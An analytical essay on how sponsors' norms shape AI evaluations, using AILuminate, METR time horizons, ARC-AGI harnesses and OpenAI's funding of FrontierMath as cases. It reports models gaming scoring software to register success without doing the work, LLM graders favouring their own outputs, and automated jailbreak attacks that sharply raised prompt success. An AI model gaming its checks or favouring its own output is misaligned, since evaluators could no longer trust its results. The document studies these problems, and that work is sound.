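# Sponsors' norms in third-party AI evaluations, benchmarks and standards

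## What does it mean for a test to carry its sponsor's norms?

Third-party AI evaluation is the testing of AI systems by organisations that neither build nor buy them. The case for it starts from a concern about companies testing their own systems. Rumman Chowdhury, the head of the nonprofit Humane Intelligence, told a workshop in October 2024 that companies "write their own tests and they grade themselves". According to Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024), a report on that workshop, outside evaluators bring independence from company interests and a wider range of expertise. But they also need funding or access to the systems, and whoever provides it has values too.

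A developer builds an AI system and usually sells it. A third-party evaluator examines the system, often for one kind of danger, such as whether it would help a person make a weapon. A benchmark maker writes a fixed set of tasks and a rule for scoring the answers, so that anyone can compare systems. A standards body sets out how people should test systems or what requirements a product must meet. Evaluators, benchmark makers and standards bodies all depend on others for money, access to the model, computing credits, data, staff or a legal mandate. Whoever supplies these is the sponsor, which may be a company, a foundation or a state, and is sometimes the developer of the system being tested. At the 2024 workshop, Lama Ahmad of OpenAI said that her company recruits outsiders to attack its models and look for new risks, arranges assessments by specialists such as government AI safety institutes,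 and supports independent research on evaluation.

Many decisions depend on test results. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) notes that regulations and companies' own commitments require risk assessments, and that decisions to release a model depend on them. Developers of the most advanced models mostly use capability thresholds, which *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) defines as levels of performance that trigger specific safeguards, so a model that scores just below a threshold can be released without those safeguards. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) lists other people who rely on scores: engineers deciding what to fix, buyers choosing a model, regulators judging whether a product is ready, and journalists reporting on progress. It also cites the European Union's AI Act, which makes accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity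 conditions for putting a high-risk system on the market.

### Favouring and built-in norms

A sponsor can affect a test in two different ways. One is favouring, which means skewing the scores towards the sponsor's own product. Suppose a company that sells a coding assistant pays for a coding benchmark. The benchmark maker lets the company see half the problems in advance, the company's engineers train the assistant on them, and it comes top. This doesn't change anyone's idea of good code. The ranking is wrong by the benchmark's own standard, and a rerun on fresh problems would correct it.

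Suppose that a foundation worried about engineered pandemics pays for a safety test of chatbots. Of the 1,000 questions, 900 concern pathogens and 100 concern everything else, from medical advice to fraud. One chatbot handles every pathogen question safely and everything else badly, and scores 90 per cent. Another does the reverse and scores 10 per cent. The foundation sells no chatbot, nobody has cheated, and the graders have marked every answer correctly. Yet the ranking depends on a judgement that pathogens deserve nine times the weight of all other harms together, and rerunning the test would only reproduce that judgement. A consumer-protection agency might well have chosen different weights and reversed the ranking. The foundation's judgement is a built-in norm, meaning a value judgement that is fixed in the test's design and affects the result.

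A test can both favour its sponsor and carry its sponsor's norms, since a company may like a norm because its product does well under it. The two still require different evidence. One can show favouring by comparing the scores with what a fair run of the same test would give, but showing a built-in norm requires asking why the test was designed as it was.

### Why every test contains value judgements

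Value-free science is an old ideal in the philosophy of science. Hoyningen-Huene (2023) explains in *Objectivity, value-free science, and inductive risk* that it allows ethical and political values to guide the choice of topic but not the assessment of evidence. By that standard, the foundation may choose pathogens as its subject, but the verdict on each chatbot should follow from the evidence alone.

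Richard Rudner attacked this position in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). He argued that scientists accept and reject hypotheses as part of their job, but evidence never verifies a hypothesis completely. Someone therefore has to decide when the evidence is strong enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner compared a drug that may contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient with a batch of machine-stamped belt buckles that may be defective. We demand far more certainty about the drug, for moral reasons. Philosophers call this the argument from inductive risk, after Carl Hempel's term for the chance of being wrong when one accepts or rejects a hypothesis.

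Suppose a grader thinks a chatbot's answer has probability *p* of being dangerous. Passing a dangerous answer (a miss) does harm *M*, and failing a harmless one (a false alarm) does harm *F*. The expected harm is *p* × *M* if the grader passes the answer and (1 − *p*) × *F* if the grader fails it, so failing it is better when *p* is greater than *F* / (*F* + *M*). If the two errors are equally bad, the cut-off is 0.5. If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the cut-off is 0.1. An answer with a 30 per cent chance of being dangerous therefore passes under the first weighting and fails under the second. The answer itself doesn't determine the ratio of *M* to *F*, but any cut-off the grader uses implies one, even if the grader has never thought about it.

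Richard Jeffrey objected in 1956 that scientists should report only the probability of a hypothesis and leave the decision to others. Rudner had anticipated this objection and answered that somebody still has to accept the hypothesis that the probability is *p*. Isaac Levi argued instead that only decisions about how to act presuppose such values, and that scientists, as scientists, decide only what to believe. Philosophers still disagree about whether these objections defeat Rudner's argument. Levi's distinction is a weaker defence for AI testing than for pure science, because setting a pass mark or a capability threshold is already a decision about how to act.

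An evaluator could apply Jeffrey's proposal by publishing raw scores and no verdict. Heather Douglas's *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) gives the best reason to think that this would not be enough. She argues that inductive risk arises before the final verdict, when researchers choose a method, describe the data and interpret them. Her examples come from studies of whether dioxin causes cancer in rats. A stricter level of statistical significance produces fewer false alarms but more misses, so it spares industry some needless regulation at greater risk to public health. A laxer level does the opposite. Using more animals would reduce both errors, but a two-year study of 200 rats already cost about $3 million. Interpretation matters as much, since countries that assumed there was a dose below which dioxin has no effect set acceptable levels roughly 100 times higher than countries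 that assumed there was none. A regulator who receives only the final figure cannot reweigh the choices the laboratory made in producing it.

Douglas also limits the argument. Values may help decide which error to risk, but wanting a conclusion to be true is never evidence for it. Values also have little role where there is almost no uncertainty, or where an error would hurt nobody outside the research. So marking a sum right or wrong carries little inductive risk, though claiming that a high score on sums shows general reasoning ability may carry a lot.

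Writers on AI evaluation have independently reached a similar position. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023) treats value judgements as unavoidable, since somebody has to decide what measured performance is "safe enough". Even the word "risk" involves value judgements. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) adopts a definition of risk that refers to consequences for something humans value, and adds that any description of a risk depends on the circumstances in which an assessor made it.

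If every test contains norms, a sponsored test is not at fault for containing one, but it is at fault if the norm is hidden or nobody has argued for it. Rudner thought that making value decisions unconsciously or haphazardly leaves part of the method "scientifically out of control", and he wanted objectivity to mean precision about which value judgements an inquiry contains. *Measuring the right thing* (2025) describes how to argue for a norm. The designer picks a particular conception of a broad idea, such as fairness as equitable distribution, breaks it into measurable parts, and justifies the parts and their weights before fixing the metric. The pandemic foundation's test would be reasonably sound if its makers stated the nine-to-one weighting and their reasons for it, because readers with other priorities could then reweight the scores. If they published only the 1,000 questions, readers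 could find the weighting by counting, but the makers would still not have argued for it.

### Three senses of "unnoticed"

A sponsor's influence can go unnoticed when the public doesn't know who the sponsor is. For example, OpenAI's funding of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath stayed secret until the company announced its o3 model.

A sponsor's norms can also go unnoticed when readers know who the sponsor is but not what effect it had. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) has contributors who include people from the European AI Office and the evaluators METR and Irregular. Its acknowledgements disclose that one contributor has funding from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, and that another holds equity in Irregular. These disclosures follow good practice, and nothing in them suggests that the funding or equity changed the paper, but readers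 can't tell from them whether it did. AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard on minimum conditions for independent evaluation, is part of the same effort to make such ties public.

The remaining possibility is that the evaluator does not see the effect either. The fullest account of how this happens comes from accounting, where companies hire, pay and can dismiss their own auditors. In 1997, *The Impossibility of Auditor Independence*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review, traced many of the profession's difficulties to that arrangement, while the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants maintained that auditors could be independent enough for users to rely on them. Enron and its auditor, Arthur Andersen, later collapsed. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) proposed that the problem is usually "moral seduction"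 more than corruption, meaning that pressures to slant a conclusion build up gradually and most professionals never notice them.

The account explains auditors' bias through several habits of mind. People with a stake in a conclusion look for evidence in its favour and examine contrary evidence more harshly, and even a superficial tie to an interested party changes how they read ambiguous information. People are also readier to approve a slanted proposal than to make one, and auditors mostly approve or reject accounts that the client has drawn up. Commitment to earlier decisions then escalates. In one illustration, an auditor accepts a borderline practice in the first year, overlooks something slightly worse in the second to avoid disowning the earlier decision, endorses a plain violation in the third, and by the fourth is helping the client with a cover-up. Auditors also answer chiefly to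 clients and superiors whose wishes they know, and people tend to shift their attitudes towards those of a known audience, not always consciously.

In hearings in 2000, the US Securities and Exchange Commission looked for a memo or email that would prove deliberate bias. Moore and colleagues reply that unconscious bias would leave no such document, because there was no corrupt intent to record. This is persuasive, but it makes the theory hard to refute in any single case, since an honest audit would leave no such document either. Evidence has to come from comparing many judgements. Their 2006 article is theoretical and ends in testable propositions. It concedes that the evidence on whether the power to hire and fire auditors lowers audit quality is indirect, and that studies of consulting fees conflict. Three of its four authors later ran experiments, reported in *Conflict of interest and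 the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010). Affiliation with an interested party influenced participants' judgements even when they had clear incentives to be objective. Their private judgements agreed with their public ones, which suggests that they believed their own biased assessments.

None of this work studied AI evaluators, so applying it to them is an inference. The inference seems reasonable for an evaluator that needs a developer's goodwill to get access to its next model. AI testing also lacks rules as settled as those of accounting, which leaves more of the ambiguity that the theory depends on. A foundation's grantee is in a different position because its funder owns no product under test. Any seduction would affect the grantee's sense of which dangers matter, and would hardly affect its verdict on one company's model.

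### From sponsor to norm

A sponsor's values can reach a test by instruction, by anticipation or by selection. With instruction, the sponsor tells people what to count. Branford and Kraft cite research finding that the labels of data annotators, who mark answers as good or bad, tend to reflect their clients' views because the annotators depend on the clients for income and follow strict criteria under supervision. Such instructions usually appear in a contract or guideline. With anticipation, the evaluator guesses what the sponsor would welcome and moves towards it without being told to, perhaps unknowingly, as moral seduction would predict.

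In selection, the sponsor funds people who already agree with it, so no one has to change their mind. Moore and colleagues observe that companies have good reason to pick auditors likely to approve their accounts, and that a client is more likely to change auditors after a critical report. Every evaluator chosen this way can be sincere and unbiased by the money, even though the funded work as a whole leans toward the sponsor's views. To detect selection, one would have to look at whom the sponsor turned down.

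A norm is tied to a sponsor, by any of these routes, if the choice would have been different under another sponsor. If the same evaluator would have weighted pathogens nine to one whoever paid, the norm is the evaluator's own. Imagining another sponsor with the same evaluator will reveal instruction and anticipation but miss selection entirely. To catch selection, one must also imagine the other sponsor choosing its own evaluator.

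Such a comparison is rarely available, but Douglas describes a case that comes close. Toxicologists at Dow Chemical published a dioxin study in 1978 that included slides of female rat livers. A pathologist reread the slides in 1980 for the US Environmental Protection Agency, and a panel of seven reread them in 1990 at the request of the paper industry. The readers counted different numbers of tumours on the same slides, and after the 1990 reading the state of Maine relaxed its rules. The sponsors may not explain the difference, because pathologists had adopted a new scheme for classifying rat liver changes in the mid-1980s, so by 1990 both the scheme and the sponsor had changed. The seven experts also disagreed among themselves under the new scheme and settled their disagreements by majority vote. A test of the sponsors' influence would have kept the scheme fixed and given each sponsor several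 independent readers.

### When every sponsor shares the norm

The counterfactual also presumes that another sponsor would have wanted something else, but Branford and Kraft give reasons to doubt that this is always so. Their August 2026 paper applies the political philosopher Iris Marion Young's work to AI benchmarks and finds four of her five "faces of oppression" there. Many researchers work to raise scores on terms controlled by rich laboratories, which also receive much of the commercial benefit (exploitation). Work that popular benchmarks do not reward, such as systems for less widely supported languages, moves to the margins of the field (marginalisation). Users and even skilled researchers must defer to measures they cannot effectively contest (powerlessness). The standards of a dominant group pass for neutral ones (cultural imperialism).

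They think this harm can arise without a villain, from many decisions that are each defensible. They still call the injustice "avoidable", a category from the theorist Maeve McKeown for cases where powerful actors could change an unjust arrangement but do not. They argue that opening benchmarks to all helps little when only well-funded firms can turn gains into products, and that advanced research is expensive partly because of the narrow idea of progress that benchmarks reward.

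This argument is about power and relies on figures from other studies. In a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, Bean and colleagues (2025) found that more than half used a contested definition of what they measured or had no definition, and that somewhat under half came with no evidence or rationale that they measured it. Another analysis, of 20 question-answering datasets, found that several had too many questions about men and Western places. These results show loose definitions and lopsided content, but they don't show that a sponsor caused either. The tilt towards Western subjects could just as easily come from where the question writers live.

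Their most useful example here is RealToxicityPrompts, a widely used benchmark for offensive language. It relies on an automated scorer called Perspective API to decide what counts as toxic, and researchers came to accept that scorer as the standard despite its known biases. A company, a foundation and a ministry could each have paid for a toxicity test then and received the same definition of toxicity. Comparing the tests would have shown no difference between sponsors, even though all three tests carried the norm.

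## At which steps of building a test do norms enter?

Norms enter a test when its builders decide what question it should answer, which harms count, which items to include, what software surrounds the model, how to score and weight the results, where to set the pass mark and what to publish. Each of these decisions can change which system ranks highest. RealToxicityPrompts, for example, uses an automated scorer, and the choice of that scorer determined what the test counts as toxic.

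AILuminate, a safety benchmark for chatbots, is a good example for every step because its makers have documented most of their choices. MLCommons, a nonprofit association that grew out of a community for measuring the speed of AI computing, released version 1.0 in December 2024. Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025) explain in *AILuminate* that a working group open to anyone settled the design by consensus, though most of its members were researchers and engineers. The paper's authors worked at companies including NVIDIA, Meta, Google, Intel, Qualcomm and Cohere, and at universities, the research organisation RAND and civil society groups such as Tattle Civic Tech in India. One of the three chairs worked at Google and the other two at universities.

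Some of these companies make chatbots that AILuminate grades. In its FAQ, *What is the AILuminate benchmark?*, MLCommons responds to the worry about conflicts of interest by pointing to its directors' legal duties, its open process and its use of several outside firms to write the prompts. It also sees little long-term incentive to "cheat". These points all concern whether the benchmark favours certain companies, and the English results in MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* show no obvious favouritism. Both of Anthropic's systems earned the second-highest grade, although no author worked there, while Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Meta's two Llama models came one grade lower. Fifteen systems are too few to rule out favouritism, however, and an open process does little about a built-in norm that most of the participants share.

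### The question

AILuminate measures how often a general-purpose chatbot gives a hazardous reply to a single message from a malicious or vulnerable person. Ghosh and colleagues want the overall grade to help non-technical people decide whether to release, buy or permit a system. Replies to harmless requests don't affect the grade. MLCommons concedes that a chatbot could pass while producing nothing useful, though it expects such systems to be outliers.

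So a refusal never lowers a chatbot's grade, whoever receives it. The makers had a fair reason to leave usefulness out, since many other benchmarks measure it and combining the two would make both harder to judge. But someone deciding whether to buy a chatbot for a pharmacy needs to know how often it refuses ordinary questions about medicines, which the grade doesn't show.

The framing of a question can affect whether a high score is seen as good or bad. In September 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that ranks AI models, launched a Cyber Index with IBM, NVIDIA, Vercel and Collinear AI as partners. The index combines three benchmarks of how well AI agents find and fix software vulnerabilities, and Artificial Analysis presents that skill as enterprise defence. An evaluator worried about hacking could run similar vulnerability-finding tasks and treat a high score as a reason for more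 safeguards.

Incentives help to explain which questions people ask. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) reviews about 100 publications from 2014 to 2024 that criticise benchmarking, and concludes that commercial and competitive pressures often put record scores ahead of wider social concerns. One of the newer criticisms it reports is "safetywashing", in which a developer presents ordinary progress as progress on safety. Developers can do this because scores on many safety benchmarks rise with a model's general ability. A sponsor that sells models would gain from a question of that kind without altering any scores.

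The review is useful for identifying objections, but the way its papers were selected means it can't show how common each fault is. Researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre started from well-cited critiques and followed their citations, and they did not include papers proposing new benchmarks by default. The review also covers benchmarking in general, so it doesn't isolate the effect of any particular sponsor.

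### The hazard taxonomy

AILuminate's hazard taxonomy has 12 categories. Five are physical hazards: violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, and indiscriminate weapons. Five are non-physical: intellectual property, defamation, non-violent crimes, hate and privacy. The other two, sexual content and specialised advice, are "contextual", meaning they may be harmless in some products.

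Drawing up a list of hazards to test means deciding what counts as harm. AILuminate's list includes copyright infringement but not social bias. MLCommons explains that bias only shows up over a longer context or repeated interactions, whereas AILuminate tests one message and one reply. Ghosh and colleagues also mention "untestable" hazards such as environmental impact. These reasons are practical, but they still mean that a chatbot's grade depends on which harms fit the test's format. A separate group is working on a test for gender stereotypes, which compares replies to pairs of prompts that differ only in the gender of the people in them.

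The definitions of a test's categories matter as much as their headings. Under the hate category, a reply may demean people for their political affiliation or profession but not for sensitive personal characteristics. Under defamation, a reply fails if it makes a false and damaging claim about a living person, but passes if the person died more than 25 years ago.

In the specialised advice category, which covers medical, legal, financial and electoral matters, advice must come with a disclaimer, and graders must ignore whether the advice is correct. A chatbot therefore fails if it gives the right voting hours for an election without a disclaimer, but passes if it recommends the wrong dose of a medicine and adds that the user should consult a doctor. A chatbot that answered all 1,000 prompts in this category accurately but never included a disclaimer would collect 1,000 violations, or 8.3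 per cent of the whole test. One that was always wrong but always included a disclaimer would collect none.

One argument for this rule is that checking 1,000 pieces of professional advice for accuracy would be slow and expensive, and a disclaimer at least prompts people to look elsewhere. But a disclaimer also protects the company that supplies the chatbot. If a patients' organisation had written the standard, it might have paid for the accuracy check instead. Nobody has shown that the companies in the working group pushed for the cheaper rule, and the volunteers may have chosen it simply because it was workable.

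Ghosh and colleagues say that an international team wrote the standard's prompts and guidelines in American English and in line with US cultural norms, and that the process had no public comment period. Yet they intend the standard for general use worldwide and apply the same policy to every language.

### The items

Items are the individual questions or tasks in a test. For AILuminate, three suppliers wrote most of the prompts, and MLCommons drew two sets of 12,000 from the same pool, one for practice and one kept secret for official results. The prompts imitate "naive" users, who ask outright for something hazardous, and "knowledgeable" users, who add a simple pretext, such as claiming to be a safety researcher. They don't imitate expert attackers, who adjust each attempt based on the last reply.

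Leaving determined attackers out of a test makes every system look safer. PRISM Eval, which contributed to AILuminate, tried automated attacks that improve step by step and found that a prompt's effectiveness rose from 8 per cent to 78 per cent in fewer than five steps. That result is preliminary and comes from the firm that built the attack tool. Leaving out determined attackers is defensible for a product aimed at the general public, who mostly aren't experts, but it would be a poor choice for judging whether a terrorist group could extract help with a weapon.

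Selecting items can also reverse a ranking, even when no item is faulty. Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking is Broken*, imagine two models that each solve half of some range of tasks. If the test maker keeps only tasks that the first solves and the second fails, the first will score 100 per cent and the second zero, although they are equally able. They say that the organisers of Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard questions, kept only items that five chosen models failed, which penalises those five and gives any newcomer an advantage. The filter has a reasonable aim, to find questions that leading models can't yet answer, but a sponsor could help its own model merely by keeping it out of the filtering group.

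Other test makers look for items where the right behaviour is in doubt. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that Scale AI developed with a US government centre. Earlier tests mostly contained plainly harmful requests, whereas these questions could help either a legitimate chemist or a dangerous one. Scale's researchers expected a model to refuse when the risk was high and the benefit low, and to answer more readily when the risk was low and the benefit high. They tested about 30 models and didn't find that pattern. The finding depends on experts' assessments of how severe each risk is, and different experts could have set a different standard for the same questions.

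### The grader

A language model often decides whether a chatbot's reply passes a test, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026). AILuminate uses a group of these models, which its makers compare to a jury. To adapt some of them to the standard, MLCommons hired two companies whose staff labelled sample replies. Three people judged each reply, and the majority decided its label.

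To handle doubtful cases, the jury's makers tuned it using entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If a grading model assigns probability *p* to a reply being unsafe, the entropy is −*p* log *p* − (1 − *p*) log(1 − *p*), which is zero when *p* is 0 or 1 and highest when *p* is one half. A threshold on entropy lets the makers trade missed violations against false alarms. MLCommons keeps its rule secret, but a simple version would pass a reply only if the grader rates it safe and the entropy, in base-2 logarithms, is below 0.5. This would fail any reply with more than about an 11 per cent chance of being unsafe. By the reasoning about errors that follows from Rudner's argument, this cut-off makes sense only if a miss is about eight times as bad as a false alarm.

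MLCommons chose a strategy of this general kind. Ghosh and colleagues prioritized a low rate of false "safe" verdicts and repeatable results, and accepted that the jury would have a high rate of false "unsafe" verdicts as a consequence. Human annotators, however, follow guidelines that require them to assume benign intent when a case is truly ambiguous. The standard therefore includes two ways of handling doubtful cases, and the official scores come from the jury's stricter approach.

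The makers argue that this does little damage to the grades, because they compare each system with reference systems that the same jury has judged. That is partly right, but false alarms still push all systems towards the same middle grade. Suppose the reference violates the standard in 2 per cent of replies and a better system does so in 1 per cent, and the jury catches every violation but also flags 1 per cent of harmless replies. The measured rates are then 2.98 and 1.99 per cent. The ratio between them is 0.67 instead of the true 0.5, which lowers the better system's grade from "Very Good" to "Good". False alarms may also affect some systems more than others, since a jury is more likely to wrongly flag a careful discussion of a dangerous subject than a flat refusal.

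AI models used as graders can also favour their own output, which researchers call self-preference. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) had language models judge summaries of news articles. The models tended to rate their own summaries above those of others, even where people saw no difference in quality. When the researchers trained models to recognise their own writing better, the preference grew. This could skew a test towards a sponsor whose model does the grading, even if nobody intends it.

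A model may prefer its own answer because that answer is better, and later work separates this from bias. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen and colleagues, 2025) used tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code, and found that stronger models' preference for their own work was often correct. Harmful self-preference persisted when the grader's own answer was wrong, but longer reasoning before the verdict reduced it. *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou and colleagues, 2025) used human ratings to account for real differences in quality and found that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet still overrated their own output and that of related models, so a grader can also favour its maker's other models.

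AILuminate's makers chose several graders partly to avoid relying on one that might favour its developer's systems. Candidates included safety models from Meta, Google and NVIDIA, and general models from Mistral. The final selection is confidential, because a developer with access to the graders could use them to filter its system's responses and earn a perfect score without the system being perfectly safe. That is a good reason for secrecy, but the secrecy also stops outsiders from replacing one grader with another to see whether the grades change. The risk of favouritism is much smaller where answers are fixed. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* includes a language model that only checks whether an answer matches the correct one, which leaves little room for the model's own preferences to affect the grade.

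Graders must also decide what to do when a model cheats. Some models find ways to make the scoring software report success without doing the work. METR, a nonprofit evaluator that relies largely on donations, estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Its June 2026 post on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave a horizon of 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it discarded those runs and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success.

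How to score a cheated task depends on what the figure is for. Employers want to know how much work the model will do without cheating, so a cheated task is worthless to them. Someone worried about dangerous abilities may not want to treat cheating as proof of inability, since the model might have been able to do the task properly. METR had already warned in May that its tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so neither of the larger figures is a sound estimate. The scoring rule therefore also determines whether the result falls within the range METR considers reliable.

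### The harness

A language model can't do much in a test without a harness, which supplies its tools and memory and sets the number of attempts. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation published two scores for the model on the same day. The test, ARC-AGI-3, is a set of interactive puzzle environments that people can solve completely. The model scored 62.7 per cent with the Foundation's Standard harness and 99.9 per cent with another called Provider Adapter, which uses features OpenAI designed for managing what the model keeps in view during a long task.

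Each harness reflects an idea of fairness. Giving every model the same software makes the comparison even, and the ARC Prize Foundation treats the 62.7 per cent as its like-for-like figure. But developers increasingly design a model together with its tools, so testing it without them could understate what a customer would get. OpenAI preferred this second view and said that its model "saturates" the benchmark. A company that sponsors a test and has good tools of its own has an obvious interest in that view, but this doesn't make the view wrong.

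Even a neutral harness favours some ways of working. Artificial Analysis ran all models in *VIALS-AA* (2026), its test of how models interpret scientific images, in its own open-source harness with tools for running code and inspecting images. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol scored about the same, 60 and 59 per cent, but Sonnet made 3.6 times as many tool calls per task. A stricter limit on tool calls might have separated their scores, but nobody has published that comparison.

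In AILuminate, the equivalent decision is what counts as the "system". MLCommons tests everything from prompt to reply, including any filters, so a company can improve its grade without changing its model. In the English results, Mistral Large earned "Fair" through its ordinary interface and "Good" with output moderation added, and the company's smaller model received the same two grades. Including the filter makes sense for a buyer who will run it, but the resulting grade may be of little use for an openly released model, because anyone who downloads the model can leave the filter off.

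### Weights and pass marks

Most tests turn many results into one number. Suppose that model A refuses 95 per cent of harmful requests and answers 70 per cent of harmless ones, while model B refuses 85 per cent and answers 90 per cent. Let *w* be the weight on refusing harmful requests, leaving 1 − *w* for answering harmless ones. The scores are

A = 0.95*w* + 0.70(1 − *w*) = 0.70 + 0.25*w*

B = 0.85*w* + 0.90(1 − *w*) = 0.90 − 0.05*w*

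The two scores are equal when 0.30*w* = 0.20, so A wins only if *w* is greater than two thirds. With equal weights, B wins by 87.5 to 82.5 per cent, and with a weight of 0.9 on refusal, A wins by 92.5 to 85.5. Both sets of measurements are correct whichever weight is used. A test like AILuminate, which has no harmless requests, in effect sets *w* to 1, so A must win.

What a weight of two thirds implies depends on how often people ask for harmful things. Suppose 1 request in 100 is harmful. Among 10,000 requests, 100 are then harmful, and A wrongly helps with 5 of them and B with 15. Of the 9,900 harmless requests, A refuses 2,970 and B refuses 990. Choosing A prevents 10 harmful answers but adds 1,980 needless refusals, so it is the better choice only if one harmful answer is more than 198 times as bad as one needless refusal. Most people would accept that many refusals to prevent help with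 a nerve agent, but not to prevent a rude joke.

AILuminate's overall grade gives every hazard category equal weight. Each of the 12 categories has 1,000 prompts in the official set, and every violating reply counts once, so a reply that infringes copyright lowers the score as much as one that helps someone build a bomb. This weighting is a value judgement that the hazards matter equally. The report also grades each hazard separately, so expert readers can focus more on those that matter for a particular use.

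Leaving a test out of an index also gives it a weight of zero. Artificial Analysis lists nine tests in its Intelligence Index, covering office work, coding, science and general knowledge. It runs a multilingual test and several health tests outside the index, so a model that improves only in Hindi or in medicine gains nothing in the ranking. The rule for scoring repeated attempts matters too. On VIALS-AA, each model tries all 161 tasks three times, and a task counts only if the model gets it right every time. Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 103 tasks, or 64 per cent. The models' scores are much closer together if one success in three is enough. The stricter rule rewards reliability, which a laboratory using the answers would want.

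The next step after choosing the weights is setting the pass mark. AILuminate's makers divide the percentage of a system's replies that violate the standard by the same percentage for a reference system. For the reference, they take the two best-scoring openly available systems with fewer than 15 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model) and use the worse of the two scores. The table gives the cut-offs and the number of violations each would allow among 12,000 replies if the reference system violated the standard in 2 or 10 per cent of its replies.

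| Grade | Violations compared with the reference | Reference at 2% | Reference at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | No comparison: at most 0.1% of replies | up to 12 | up to 12 |
| Very Good | At most half as many | up to 240 × 0.5 = 120 | up to 1,200 × 0.5 = 600 |
| Good | Between 0.5 and 1.5 times as many | 120 to 360 | 600 to 1,800 |
| Fair | From 1.5 to 3 times as many | 360 to 720 | 1,800 to 3,600 |
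| Poor | 3 times as many or more | 720 or more | 3,600 or more |

In mid-2026 MLCommons still listed the safety test as version 1.0 with these cut-offs, although its FAQ referred to a version 1.1 that added French. The scale gives a "Good" to a chatbot that is about as safe as the best small open models of the day, which is a norm that is easy to overlook. A chatbot with 1,500 violating replies would be "Poor" against the first reference and "Good" against the second, even though users would get the same replies.

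The method also ensures that at least two existing systems earn "Good" or better, no matter how dangerous the whole field is. In the English results, 12 of the 15 systems reached that level. MLCommons describes "Good" both as a "competitive" level of safety and as the "minimum acceptable" level. Calling a level competitive is a statement about the market, but calling it acceptable is a moral claim that a comparison with other products can't establish.

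Ghosh and colleagues chose relative grades to reflect what current technology can achieve. They expect the reference to improve over time and raise the standard for everyone, while the fixed target for "Excellent" gives developers a goal beyond outperforming other systems. This is a fair defence of the scale as a way to encourage progress. A fixed limit would also need a justification, and if no system could meet it, buyers couldn't use it to tell which one was safer. But the defence is weaker when a reader uses the grade to decide whether any of the systems is safe enough to release. The grades are not an absolute measure of safety, as AIwire's *Shining a Light on AI Risks* (2024) reported at the launch.

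### What is published

Outsiders can see only those norms that the test's owner publishes. For AILuminate, MLCommons publishes the hazard definitions, the cut-offs and a tenth of the practice prompts. It withholds the official prompts, the jury and the failed replies from the official test, so that developers can't train their models to pass. Wohnig and colleagues accept that private tests reduce this contamination but object that they leave all authority with the test's owner. Readers can disagree with AILuminate's definition of defamation, but they can't check how the jury applied it to a particular reply.

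Deciding which systems appear in the results also requires judgement. For the first release, MLCommons chose vendors of the greatest public interest and also offered sponsors the option of appearing. Inclusion brings attention, though it doesn't improve a system's grade. The French edition of MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* names three systems, from xAI, Tencent and NVIDIA, that qualified but do not appear in the results. Their providers had either prohibited benchmarking or asked for the results to be left out. Letting companies withdraw respects their wishes but disadvantages buyers, and it could make the published field look safer than the real one if weak systems withdraw more often. Naming the missing systems partly remedies this, because readers at least know which ones are absent.

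METR and the ARC Prize Foundation went further in the cases above by publishing the results under each alternative. A reader who thinks cheating should count as failure, or that every model should use the same harness, can use the figure that fits that view. Readers can also see how much the choice of norm affects the result, which for GPT-5.6 Sol changed by a factor of more than 20. The headline number still depends on a norm, though, and news reports will usually repeat only one figure.

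In February 2026, MLCommons announced an assurance programme backed by KPMG, Google, Microsoft and Qualcomm (MLCommons 2026). It plans to condense benchmark results into a risk label for non-specialists, which companies could use to choose suppliers. The programme will also offer developers practice tests while they are still adjusting their models. If it succeeds, the disclaimer rule and the equal weighting of hazards would affect how companies build chatbots as well as how others grade them, but purchasing managers would see only the label and not the rules behind it.

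## What happens when an AI company pays for the test?

FrontierMath is the best-documented case of an AI company paying for a test used to evaluate its own models. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, introduced the set of several hundred unpublished mathematics problems in November 2024. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days. On 20 December 2024 OpenAI announced its o3 model and reported that it had solved 25.2 per cent of the problems. No earlier model had solved more than 2 per cent. The same day, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, Epoch added a line to the fifth version of its paper thanking OpenAI for its "support in creating the benchmark". Until then the public had no way of knowing that OpenAI had funded the test.

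### The FrontierMath contract

Epoch AI set out the terms a month later in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owns them. It has the statements and solutions, except for a holdout set of 50 problems, for which it gets only the statements. Epoch may test any company's models and publish the results, but it can't show the problems to anyone else without OpenAI's written permission. Epoch also needed permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement, which it asked for before the November launch and got only shortly before the o3 announcement.

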